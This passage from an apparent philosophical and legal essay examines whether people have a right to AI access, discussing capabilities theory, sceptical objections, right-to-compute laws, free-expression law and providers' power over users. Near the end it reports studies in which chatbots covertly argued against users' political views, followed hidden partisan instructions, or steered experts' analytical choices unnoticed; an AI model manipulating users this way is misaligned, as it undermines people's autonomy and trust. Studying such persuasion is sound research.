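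Practical access means being able to use the material tools. In *AI and Social Justice*, a later essay on the Blog of the APA, Buccella puts the minimum at a computer, high-speed internet and some basic software. Intellectual access means being able to learn how AI works and where it goes wrong. To explain the two kinds of access, she imagines an alien who settles in a city where bicycles are the only means of transport. The city must offer a free bicycle and some education about bicycles to anyone who wants them, and must not penalise people who don't.

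Buccella supports P2 by going through seven of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. Rescue services use machine learning to predict disasters and plan evacuations, hospitals use it to allocate beds, and social media have changed what people expect of friends. Some of the changes are bad. For example, software that screens job applications can make it easier to get away with discrimination. She grants that AI may not yet have fully transformed people's relation to other species, but thinks it might soon.

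### A condition or only a route

Buccella admits that she has no "principled criterion" for deciding when AI has transformed a capability, and hopes that her examples together make up for this. The examples do make it plausible that AI affects almost everything on Nussbaum's list, but most of them concern systems that organisations run. Patients need their hospital to allocate beds well, but they don't need access to the software it uses. Buccella's article appeared in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Better examples are available now, such as tenants and farmers who put their own questions to a chatbot.

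Even with better examples, P6 is only the claim that becoming a condition for a capability is one way a technology can change it. Ratti and Graves describe several kinds of change. A tool can expand a capability, as bicycles do; reshape institutions, as telemedicine alters the relationship between patients and doctors; or alter people's idea of what a capability is, as social media have done with friendship. None of these changes makes the tool a condition for the capability. For example, people can still have close friends without social media.

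Buccella is aware of the distinction. She argues against philosophers who treat smartphones and similar devices as extensions of the mind, because on their view AI only provides "new material routes" to capabilities that stay the same at their core. She claims that AI changes how people judge whether someone has a capability at all. That may be true, but a technology can raise a standard without being the only way to meet it. Cars changed how easily people expect to get around, and a city with good trains can still meet those expectations. Her analogy works because the alien's city has nothing but bicycles. If the city also ran buses, the alien would have a claim to transport but not to a bicycle in particular.

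A formal model by London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, can supply the criterion that Buccella lacks, although they designed it for another purpose, to define when an AI system benefits someone. They represent what a person does and is as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for the person's resources, s for the conditions of the society, c for the person's own characteristics, and f for the way the person chooses to use the resources. At the moment of choice the person can vary x, within limits, and f, but not s or c. All the values of b within reach make up the person's freedom. London and Heidari then single out the ways of living that keep the person at or above a minimum level of every basic capability, and call these the person's real freedom. Everyone, they hold, is entitled to have at least one such way of living within reach.

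On this model, AI is a condition of the minimum for a person if losing it, with nothing else changed, would leave them no way to live above the minimum. Take a blind man who lives alone and can read his post only with an AI app that reads aloud from his photos of it. Without the app he misses hospital appointments and court dates, so for him it is a condition. If the council starts sending someone to read to him every other day, he has another way to get his post read, and the app is no longer a condition. It is also not a condition for a sighted neighbour who uses the same app only to read foreign menus.

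The criterion still depends on what else is available. That was a problem for the linkage argument, because it seemed that a government could turn AI into a human right by closing its legal aid offices. The capabilities view avoids that result. Before the offices closed, tenants already had a claim to be able to defend themselves. They have the same claim afterwards, but the government has fewer ways to meet it.

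London and Heidari also distinguish weak benefit from meaningful benefit. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives most people a weak benefit, a small convenience that does not advance their main plans. A benefit is meaningful if it improves a person's basic capabilities or advances the plans that matter most to them. For example, a small business owner who cannot afford custom software might use generative AI to build web pages and write marketing material. Maria could benefit in the same way with her restaurant, but this does not show that anyone owes her the tool. Above the minimum, London and Heidari give people a claim to pursue their plans without others restricting them, and regard help with those plans as admirable.

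### The freedom to refuse

Nussbaum writes that promoting capabilities "is not the same as making people function in a certain way". Buccella therefore counts the freedom to opt out among the conditions that a society must meet, so a right to AI on this view includes a right not to use it. These rights are compatible, just as people who have the right to vote may abstain. In Hohfeld's terms, someone can have a claim to a service and also a liberty not to use it.

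The liberty to refuse AI is worth little if people must sacrifice too much to use it. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes this point about algorithms in general, which people can no longer avoid without extreme sacrifice. Applied to AI, Buccella's rule that nobody should suffer for not riding a bicycle would require a benefits office with an AI assistant to keep a telephone line that a person answers, and a school with AI tutors to offer teaching without them. The human service would also have to be good enough to count as an alternative. If the chatbot settles a claim in a day and the paper form takes nine months, most people will not feel free to choose the form. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes cases where people appear to choose but have less of the agency they need to do so.

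Lawyers have begun to discuss the same problem with the internet. *The Right Not to Use the Internet* (Kloza, Kużelewska and colleagues, 2025) collects work on how going online has gone from optional to obligatory in practice. In *The Right to Remain Offline in the Digital Transformation Era*, Dao (2026) compares Vietnam with the European Union and warns that public services and courts shut people out when they can be reached only online. An argument on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, builds on rulings in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a certain behaviour, or a certain means of carrying it out, cannot be imposed. The point about means matters here because a state may well be entitled to require a tax return but not to require people to file it by talking to a chatbot.

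Some of this literature treats staying offline as a way of protecting other rights. The chapter *Non-use of the Internet as human rights enabler?* makes this argument about privacy and health. It reverses the linkage argument, and both versions can be sound for different people. Custers (2022), in *New digital rights*, lists both a right to be offline and a right to internet access.

People may also want to avoid using AI or to stop others from using it on them. Declining to use a chatbot takes no effort, but keeping AI out of an insurer's decision or a doctor's diagnosis requires the insurer or doctor to work differently, which a right of access does not make them do. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed a right for patients to refuse AI. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes a weak version, which lets patients refuse diagnosis and treatment planning done entirely by AI,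 and a strong version, which lets them refuse any involvement of AI. Ploug and Holm think that arguments from autonomy and discrimination support only the weak version. They base the strong one on patients' right to act on rational concerns about how AI will affect health care as a whole.

That ground looks too broad. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) contains the objection that a right to act on rational concerns would let patients refuse any practice they have such concerns about. Opting out can also be impractical, since a hospital cannot easily run its bed allocation with one patient left out. In such cases, strong safeguards may have to replace the right to opt out, and according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), regulators seem to offer people either an opt-out or safeguards. The weak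 version is much easier to defend, as long as clinicians tell patients when AI is involved, since patients cannot refuse something they do not know about.

Buccella concludes, surprisingly, that people may need AI to opt out of it. Her example is a patient from an ethnic minority whose doctor recommends a therapy on the advice of an AI system. The data behind the advice may carry old medical biases, so the patient needs to be able to find out what the data contain to decide freely whether to follow the advice. Buccella does not want every patient to have to study databases, so she gives the task to a public authority with the right knowledge and tools. This is sensible, but it weakens P7. If an authority can secure the patient's freedom to refuse, the patient needs a competent authority and a doctor who will listen, but not necessarily personal access to AI.

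A right to AI and a right to live without it are therefore compatible in principle, but they can compete for money. Once everyone has an account, a ministry has an excuse to close its counters, and the blind man's council may decide that the app makes the reader unnecessary. He would then need the app again to reach his minimum. London and Heidari observe that such reliance itself creates high stakes, because any fault in the system now threatens something the person cannot do without. Their model describes a person at the moment of a single interaction, so it does not follow such changes over time.

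One of their conditions bears on the closing of the counters. An interaction is permissible only if every way of living that was among the best open to a person, by that person's own values, remains available or has an equally good replacement. A widower who values his weekly talk with a bank clerk could object on this ground even if the chatbot handles his money perfectly. Taken literally, though, the condition would also forbid the closing of a village bookshop that one customer loved. It seems more reasonable to require human alternatives where basic capabilities are at stake, and to treat the end of the widower's talks as a loss that a society may weigh against others.

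### What a person could claim

Under the capabilities view, people can claim whatever they need to reach the minimum, and what they need depends on who and where they are. The blind man may have a claim to the app this year and to either the app or a reader next year. The K'iche'-speaking tenant has a claim to be able to defend himself, and the city can meet it with an interpreter, a lawyer or a model that works in his language. London and Heidari say it will always be an ethical question whether to add to a person's resources, improve their skills or change the surrounding society. Nobody has a permanent claim to AI itself, and the city would not fulfill its duty to the tenant just by giving him an account.

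The capabilities view also applies to people who never use AI. Sahebi and Formosa argue that the AI industry makes it harder for many people in low- and middle-income countries to reach the threshold of the central capabilities, through mining, low pay and the distress some AI workers suffer on the job. If guaranteeing access for one population increased those harms, they would count against the guarantee under this view.

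This flexibility makes such claims hard to administer. An official can check in a minute whether someone has an account, but needs far longer to judge whether that person can understand a lease. Because Nussbaum's threshold is unclear and Sen leaves the priorities to public reasoning, two honest officials could reach different answers about the same tenant. A legislature might therefore reasonably give everyone the same basic service, as a rough substitute for assessing each person, and spend the savings on interpreters and human advisers for people the service does not help.

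## The sceptical view: no one clearly owes the access

Sceptics about a right to AI think that nobody clearly owes anyone access until a legislature promises everyone a basic AI service and names who must supply it. They can still think AI is extremely useful. But supplying it takes somebody's money, labour and machines, and sceptics want to know who should provide these and why it should be them.

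### Nozick's argument from ownership

The libertarian version comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). For Nozick, rights limit what people may do to one another by forbidding killing, theft and fraud, and everyone can respect them all at once by leaving other people alone. A right to be given something cannot be respected that way, because providing it takes materials and work that already belong to somebody. Nozick concluded that there is no general right to goods, only claims to particular things that people have made, bought or been given. He put taxes on earnings on a par with forced labour, since they make some people work for other people's purposes.

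Every answer from a chatbot uses electricity and chip time that a company has paid for. On Nozick's view, a right to those answers would be a right to other people's property. If taxes funded the access, that property would be the taxpayers' instead of the company's.

Nozick did accept one limit on ownership, which he adapted from John Locke. Nobody may take something out of common use if this leaves others worse off, so the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from ordinary chemicals may sell it only on his own terms, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never invented it. An AI company looks more like the researcher, because others can still use the public texts it trains a model on. A company that bought nearly all the advanced chips on the market would be closer to the owner of the water hole,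 but the natural remedy would be to make it give up some chips, which would not give anyone free access to its AI.

Many people reject Nozick's starting point. The Oxford political theorist David Miller asks what use freedom of speech is to someone who is starving or dying of malaria, and thinks a list of purely negative rights puts less essential interests ahead of more essential ones. That is a good reason to recognise a right to food, but a much weaker reason to recognise a right to AI, because few people without a chatbot are as badly off as people without food.

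### Cranston's three tests

In his 1967 essay *Human Rights, Real and Supposed*, the British political philosopher Maurice Cranston argued that the social and economic rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 were not human rights. He thought a real human right must be practicable, universal and of paramount importance. His main example was the right to periodic holidays with pay. He argued that it was not universal, because only employees have an employer to pay for their holidays. It was also not of paramount importance, because a holiday is a pleasure, while paramount duties concern things like rescuing people from great distress. He thought a right to social security was not practicable, because many governments were too poor to provide it.

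Whether AI access is practicable depends on the level of service. Many governments could probably provide a modest text service that works on an ordinary phone, but nobody could now give every person on earth heavy use of a frontier model. Access does better on universality than paid holidays do, since a self-employed fisherman can use a chatbot too. Paramount importance is the hardest test for it to meet. People ask chatbots for recipes and birthday poems as well as for help with an eviction notice, and a service used mostly for recipes and poems would be closer to Cranston's holidays than to an ambulance. A defender could reply, using Reglitz's systemic argument, that a general tool can matter a great deal because it supports many rights at once. Whether access passes Cranston's test would then depend on evidence of how well the tool supports those rights.

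Amartya Sen has a good answer to the objection that access to AI is impracticable. No state can prevent every murder, so if a right existed only where someone could fully guarantee it, there would be no right to life. A right can be a reason to build what does not exist yet. But this answer does not show that access to AI is important enough to be a right, or settle who should do the building.

### O'Neill and the missing debtor

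The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has pressed that last question hardest. She argues that a right against interference has clear duty-bearers from the start, while a right to goods or services does not, though she does not object to helping the poor or to taxing people for it. Everyone has a duty not to torture, so it is clear who has violated a tortured prisoner's right, but if a child has no school, it is unclear who has wronged the child until some institution has settled whose job it was to provide one. Defenders of such rights often say that institutions can be set up. In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), O'Neill replied that "they must be institutionalized: if they are not there is no right". In *Global justice* (2004), she argued that some states are too weak to secure such rights, and that the "international community" may be too weak as well, so defenders cannot simply assign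 the duty to governments.

Philosophers call this the claimability objection. Stephanie Collins, in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, states it precisely. For a good such as food or education to be claimable as a human right, three things must hold:

1. One or more specific agents owe the good to each human, and wrong any human who does not get it from them.
2. They owe it independently of any particular institutional arrangements.
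3. Each human, or a representative, may use threats or coercion to get it.

The trouble comes from combining the first two conditions with the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. No person, company or state can feed everyone, so none of them owes food to everyone. If each owes food only to some people, such as its own family or citizens, a person without a family or a working state may have no one to claim it from. If each may choose whom to help, a person whom nobody chooses cannot say that any particular agent has wronged them. An institution could match helpers to claimants, but that gives up the second condition.

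The mismatch is unusually large with AI, because everyone is a claimant but only a few private companies, most of them in the United States and China, run the strongest models. Suppose a teacher in Malawi demands an account. OpenAI can ask why it should provide one when Google could, and Google can ask the same about OpenAI. She might turn to her own government instead. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) treats the state as the natural bearer of positive duties, and most people would agree. But a government that runs no strong model of its own has to buy the service abroad or buy hardware to run an open-weight model. Collins discusses a similar difficulty with health care in Gaza. Medical equipment has to cross borders controlled by Israel and Egypt, so perhaps no single authority could guarantee adequate care.

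A single company could not feed everyone, but it might be able to offer a very basic chatbot to everyone with an internet connection. If so, the claim that no agent could provide universal access is weaker for AI than for most goods. The company still could not reach people without a connection, and it could still ask why the duty fell on it and not on its competitors.

### Shue's three duties

Henry Shue's reply to the sceptics starts from his refusal to sort rights into negative and positive. He argues that every basic right comes with three kinds of duty: to avoid depriving people of what the right protects, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those who are deprived anyway. For physical security, these are duties not to assault people, to run police and courts, and to look after victims. The second and third cost a great deal of money, even though security is the standard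 example of a negative right. Pogge (1995) makes a similar point about freedom from degrading treatment. To secure it for domestic servants, a society may have to make sure that they can read, know their rights and have enough economic security not to fear losing their jobs.

A right to subsistence often requires no handouts. In one of Shue's examples, a landowner in a poor village grows black beans that the villagers buy. A man from the capital offers him a contract to grow flowers for export instead, and the landowner accepts and lays off most of his workers. The price of beans rises, and the families who can no longer afford them go hungry. These families had not needed anyone to give them food before, but they did need protection from a contract that took their food supply away.

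The same three duties fit AI fairly well. A government that blocks a lawful AI service violates the duty not to deprive. The duty to protect could mean stopping a company from closing accounts without notice or reason. The duty to aid would mean paying for people who cannot afford access. A sceptic can accept the first duty, and perhaps the second for people who already have a contract, without accepting the third.

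Shue's reply therefore defeats one sceptical argument, that rights to provision differ from other rights because they cost money. The reply is especially strong against Nozick, because he wanted a minimal state to protect everyone from force and fraud, and protection is expensive. But it does not answer O'Neill. Collins grants that protection from assault faces the claimability problem too, but points out that the core of the right does not, because everyone can refrain from assault today without any institution. Similarly, a person can claim from everyone that they not interfere with her access to AI, but it is still unclear who must provide that access.

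### Duties without a fixed address

Another reply is that a duty can be real even if nobody has settled exactly what each person must do. Sen's example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported, with a good deal of exaggeration, that dozens of neighbours saw or heard the attack and did nothing. The killer broke what Immanuel Kant called a perfect duty, in this case the specific duty not to kill, while the neighbours broke an imperfect one. No particular neighbour had the job of helping, but each had a duty to consider what he or she could reasonably do, and those who simply shut the window failed in it.

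Collins accepts that there is such a duty but denies that it amounts to a right to goods. If everyone owes the teacher in Malawi reasonable consideration, she has a right to consideration, and she could receive all of it and still have no account. Collins also thinks Sen leaves people too much freedom to decide what the duty requires. She would narrow that freedom with four rules. An agent should look for measures that it reasonably believes would bring some people closer to having the good, exclude any that might be wrong, choose the one with the highest expected value, and settle ties by lot rather than on a whim.

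This version carries over to AI and places real demands on the companies, but it may not lead them to provide AI. Collins's rights concern goods such as education, and one of her examples of promoting education is giving to a charity that cures children's intestinal worms. A company that followed her rules honestly might find that paying for worm treatment improves schooling more than offering free chatbots does.

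Elizabeth Ashford, another British philosopher, argued in 2006 that a group can violate people's human rights even when nobody can say which member wronged which victim. For example, if forty factories each put a little poison into a river and people downstream fall ill, no victim can trace their illness to one factory, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's rights were violated. Collins objects that blaming a whole group is unfair to members who did their part or more. That is a reason to blame only the factories that polluted, but it doesn't show that the victims had no right.

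In the case of AI, Ashford's reply supports complaints about harm better than demands for access. Suppose a thousand employers screen applicants with similar software, and it wrongly rejects a woman everywhere because of a gap in her work history. No single employer owed her a job, but together they have shut her out of work, so Ashford's argument applies directly. Companies that run chatbots have done nothing like this to someone who merely lacks an account. To use Ashford's argument for access, a defender would first have to show that the spread of AI leaves people without it worse off than before.

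The reply that carries over best is to drop Collins's second condition. Jesse Tomalty (2014) argued that the claimability objection has force against human rights understood as moral rights that people have simply as humans. Others understand human rights "politically", as norms that states have worked out since 1945 to govern how they treat people. On this view, institutions can be part of the right from the beginning, and each state is usually responsible first for the people in its territory. Kahn (2020) takes a related view, on which some human rights are standards that a society's structure must meet. A right to AI could exist in this way, but states would have to create it, since no human rights treaty contains one yet. Sceptics like O'Neill need not disagree, because she said only that people must first build such rights.

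### Right-to-compute laws

Sceptics can also accept a right to use AI without interference, and some American legislators have started writing this liberty into law. Governor Greg Gianforte signed Montana's Right to Compute Act on April 16, 2025 (Center for Data Innovation, *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, 2025). Its sponsors based it on the state constitution's protections for property and free expression. The Act requires government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" (Montana Legislature, *Right to Compute Act*, 2025). This wording matches strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to laws burdening constitutional rights. The Act's definition of computational resources covers hardware, software,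 algorithms, networks and even analog tools.

A compelling interest has to be "of the highest order", and no less restrictive means may be able to achieve it. The legislature listed four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
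- preventing or stopping nuisances from data centres.

The list of interests is open, so a court could accept others. The test is demanding, but it is less clear which restrictions it applies to. The Act covers restrictions "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If this phrase describes every restriction on computing, the Act protects a great deal. If it limits the Act to restrictions that actually infringe those rights, the Act adds little to the protection the state constitution already gives.

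Suppose Maria's restaurant were in Billings, Montana, and the city banned restaurants from using AI to set their prices. She could challenge the ban under the Act, and the city would have to justify it. But the Act doesn't help her when her free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges, because the right to compute restrains only state and local government, and no part of the Act obliges anyone to supply her with AI. Her insurer has the same protection. If a state agency ordered insurers to have a person review every denial that AI recommends, an insurer could argue that the order restricts its use of computing. So the right to compute can get in the way of the human alternatives that would make AI less necessary for her.

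A further objection is that Montana's law is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can override it with another statute and can declare that its new restriction meets the test. The right to compute therefore mainly limits cities, counties and state agencies. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) fits this reading, since it appears in a chapter titled "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property". A constitutional amendment would bind the legislature as well. New Hampshire lawmakers proposed one, and Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* placed it, with Montana's bill, at the front of a "libertarian-oriented backlash" to the bipartisan effort to set AI guardrails.

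They also tried an ordinary bill, HB 1124. A committee backed it 15–0 and the state's House passed it in March 2026, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026). In May the Senate sent it to interim study, which stops a bill for the session. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, had supported it. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* noted that it would have made New Hampshire the second state, after Montana, with such a law. Legislators in Ohio and South Dakota have considered similar bills, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

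Gizmodo complains that these laws suit companies racing to build data centres. Montana lets governments act against data-centre nuisances such as noise, but a county that wanted to limit data centres because of rising electricity bills would have to argue that cheap electricity is an interest of the highest order. Supporters answer that regulation hurts ordinary users too. The Center for Data Innovation argues that expansive rules raise costs and widen the divide between people with advanced AI tools and people without them. That may well be true of some rules, but lower costs help only people who can pay them.

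### Aswad on the right to receive AI output

Evelyn Aswad, an American law professor, argues in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026) that much of this liberty already exists in international law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, protects people's freedom to look for information and ideas of every sort, to receive them and to pass them on, even across borders. Aswad concludes that information "of any kind" includes the output of generative AI. The user holds the right, so it does not matter whether a machine can have free speech. Article 19 also protects the output when people pass it on as part of their own speech.

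The argument has support elsewhere. At a symposium summarised by The Future of Free Speech (2023), the legal scholar Joan Barata called the application of Article 19 to AI unexplored territory. He thought the article most likely protects AI-generated content, since it covers information whether people or machines create it. *Speech without a Speaker*, Marco Bassini's article on European constitutional law, also draws on the right to receive information. American law is less settled, and *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) describes First Amendment protection for AI output as an open legal question.

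If Aswad is right, a government that restricts AI output must meet the treaty's conditions: the restriction must be set out in a clear law, serve a legitimate aim such as public health or the rights of others, and be necessary for that aim. A ministry that blocked a chatbot because it criticised the president would fail because it had no legitimate aim. An order to fix a privacy problem before the service resumed could meet the conditions.

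Aswad's argument applies better to a chatbot that answers questions than to an AI agent that books flights or moves money, because carrying out a transaction is more than giving information. It also does not entitle anyone to be supplied with AI, just as the right to read newspapers does not by itself oblige the state to buy people subscriptions.

Aswad does argue that providers of general-purpose AI should respect their users' freedom of expression, because international standards on business and human rights call on companies to respect human rights in their operations. *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* proposes checkable criteria for providers' rules on disinformation, based on Article 19's tests. Under such criteria a provider could still refuse some requests, but only under clear rules with a legitimate purpose. The international standards are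 mostly not binding law, and a company that followed them perfectly could still charge more than Maria can pay.

### The worry about too many rights

Some sceptics fear that a right to AI would weaken the rights people already have. The political theorist Eddy describes critics who accuse activists of "debasing the currency" of human rights by attaching the term to more and more doubtful claims. Cranston had a similar worry about a right to paid holidays.

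Adding new rights does not devalue existing ones quite as printing money devalues a currency. A prisoner's claim not to be tortured is no weaker because the Universal Declaration also mentions holidays, and it would be hard to show that the holiday clause has emboldened torturers. Aswad's argument also adds no new right, since it applies one that states accepted decades ago. A court that had to give an unrepresented tenant an AI assistant as part of a fair hearing would likewise be applying an existing right.

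The more realistic danger is that a government could use a new right to improve its reputation. A state that jails journalists could give every citizen an approved chatbot and report this to the United Nations as progress on human rights. O'Neill's demand offers some protection, because a government would find it much harder to claim credit for an announcement alone if a right to AI specified who must supply what and let people take the supplier to court.

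## The view that access without control leaves people dependent on providers

Some critics would object even if a legislature did everything the sceptics ask by naming a supplier, paying for an account for every resident, and letting people sue if the account never arrived. Their objection is that the company would still decide what the account can do, what it costs beyond the free amount, and who may keep it. They can draw on republicanism, a tradition in political theory (unrelated to the American party) that defines freedom as not living at another's mercy.

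### Well served and still at someone's mercy

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the tradition its best-known modern statement in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with a kind master may never be beaten and may come and go as he likes, so nobody interferes with him. Pettit thinks it would be absurd to call this slave about as free as a citizen, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Freedom, on this view, requires more than the absence of interference. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does.

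Interference is arbitrary in this sense when nothing forces the party that interferes to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A tax that voters can contest and repeal interferes with people without dominating them.

Suppose that Maria, the restaurant owner in Frazier's example, has a guaranteed account with one company, and that it gives her good advice every day for a year. At any point the company could close the account, halve her allowance, or change the model so that its answers about landlords became vaguer, and she would have no say. On Pettit's view the company dominates her in this respect however good the advice is. Better service would also lead her to rely on it more, and she might let her bookkeeper go or lose the skill of doing the accounts herself. A guarantee that gave her an account on the company's ordinary terms could therefore deepen her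 dependence.

How much a user depends on an AI provider varies with how easily she can leave. The political theorist Frank Lovett, who developed a theory close to Pettit's, makes dependence part of the definition of domination and measures the degree of dependence by how hard it is to leave. Pettit has similarly argued that a worker who can easily find another employer is not at the boss's mercy.

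Maria's landlord also has power over her. A tenant who does not know the law is largely at her landlord's mercy, and a chatbot that explains her legal defences reduces that power. Her landlord wants her out, while the AI company has no particular interest in whether she keeps her restaurant. A republican has to count both the landlord's power and the company's, and on balance having the chatbot account might leave Maria freer.

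Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, would go further. They hold that people are less free only to the extent that interference is probable, and a company is very unlikely to single out Maria. Pettit answers that people who are safe only because a powerful party happens to be well disposed toward them must keep its goodwill. That answer is weaker here than in the case of the slave, since Maria cannot flatter a company that does not know she exists, though such a company can also do her serious harm without noticing.

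### What providers can do

A company can quickly withdraw a model that people rely on, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others had come to treat it as a companion. After loud protests, OpenAI restored it within days for paying subscribers but not for free users. Those subscribers had no claim to the model, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026.

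People depend on AI providers because the contracts give them little control over the service. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that six companies offered European consumers in November 2025 for the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek. All six companies reserved the power to change the service without notice. None clearly described the features it was providing or promised any level of quality, and paying customers accepted the same terms as free users.

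Companies can also close accounts. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed an infection on his small son's body because a nurse had asked for pictures before an appointment. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and Google disabled his account, which held his email, contacts and phone service. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account, the New York Times reported in 2022. People now use the same kind of account to sign in to Gemini, so someone in his position could lose the chatbot too.

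All six companies that Pandit and colleagues studied could suspend or terminate users for breaking the rules, and none explained which breaches lead to which penalty. Anthropic also reserved the power to degrade a user's service, without explaining what that meant. Four of the six offered some human involvement in decisions to suspend or terminate, while DeepSeek and Mistral, the maker of Le Chat, did not mention any. Users are solely responsible for what the model writes as well as for what they type, so a person could in principle lose an account over text that the company's own model produced. Users also cannot always tell what would count as a breach. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares five companies' rules and finds gaps and vague wording, with some companies offering only a few unspecific rules on a subject.

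Whole countries can lose access in the same way. OpenAI offers its services only in places on a list it maintains, which does not include China. Developers there had found ways to use its models anyway, but in June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Baidu and other Chinese companies promptly offered free tokens to developers who switched. China's own AI industry could supply a replacement, but most countries would have had no domestic alternative.

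A company's broadest power is to rewrite the contract itself. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, collected the terms of 86 products between January and May 2025, drawn from a venture-capital firm's list of the fifty most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. In 76 of the 86, the provider could change the terms at any time and the user could not. In 47, whichever side could change the terms had no meaningful duty to tell the other. Some companies only update the "last revised" date on a web page, and research that Newman and Sawicki cite found that only 0.2 percent of internet users in a large sample clicked through to such terms.

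Other clauses make it hard for users to do anything about a bad decision. Of the 86 sets of terms, 73 purported to rule out claims for negligence, and just over half sent disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces a court. Seventy-five required users to compensate the provider for various losses, while only two companies promised to protect users against copyright lawsuits over the system's output. Newman and Sawicki suspect that an AI tool wrote the terms for Janitor AI, a chatbot service, which appear to send disputes to the courts of a nonexistent "Netherlands County" in California.

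These contracts are not unusually harsh by the standards of the internet. Newman and Sawicki found compulsory arbitration less often than an earlier study did among online businesses generally. Courts also sometimes refuse to enforce arbitration clauses. In 2025 an American federal appeals court held that an arbitration agreement was worthless under state law because the company could rewrite the contract on its own, although most American courts do enforce clauses that let one side change the terms. In Europe, all six companies that Pandit and colleagues studied promised thirty days' notice of new terms, during which a customer could accept or leave. European consumer law may partly explain this, though these companies are also more prominent than many in the American sample.

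People put up with terms like these for photo storage and music. The terms are a serious problem only if people cannot easily do without the service, which is what defenders of a right to AI access say about AI. The stronger the linkage argument is, the harder it is to accept that one party can change the terms at will.

### Power over opinion

A provider also decides how its model answers, and could use this to steer people without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot built to argue covertly against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried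 to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they mostly assign people to openly persuasive conversations, and a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

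This is evidence against the strongest version of the republican worry. Pettit's definition requires a power to exist, even if nobody uses it, and a company that can barely change its users' politics has little power over them in that respect. This evidence also fits *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which looked for signs that persuasive AI was changing opinion in the real world and found none.

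However, the result concerns one policy on which people already had a view, and it covers only eight weeks, while people may use a chatbot for years. It is also weak evidence about elections. A one-point shift in the same direction across a whole electorate could decide a close vote, but the researchers pushed each person away from their own view, so supporters and opponents of the policy moved in opposite directions. The 21 points also show that AI can be very persuasive once someone agrees to debate with it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat world championship debaters and professional canvassers in conversation, mostly because it could supply more information faster. A popular chatbot that regularly invited its users to debate a policy might have much more influence than one that waited for the subject to come up.

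People seem easier to steer when they have no view to begin with. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* describes an experiment in which chatbots had hidden instructions to take a liberal or conservative line on obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that a few messages were enough to influence people.

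The effect can be larger still when people hand over part of a decision. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of several choices between two defensible options, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. On the analytical choices they followed the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. The agent had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, about 17 points, which could be due to chance in so small a sample.

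The agents argued honestly for reasonable options, so the experiment does not show that a company could persuade experts to choose unreasonable ones. But Maria, too, often chooses between reasonable options. She probably has firm views about taxes but none about whether to accept her insurer's settlement offer. A slight bias in the model could decide that for her, and she might well remember the decision as her own.

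### A right to share in governing AI

One response is to give the people affected a share in the decisions. The "Right to AI" that Mushkani and colleagues propose is modelled on the "right to the city", which the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre put forward in 1968. Lefebvre objected to experts each managing a separate piece of city life, and held that residents should shape the city together. The right is collective because, although a resident might claim a flat for herself, she can only decide the route of a new road with other people.

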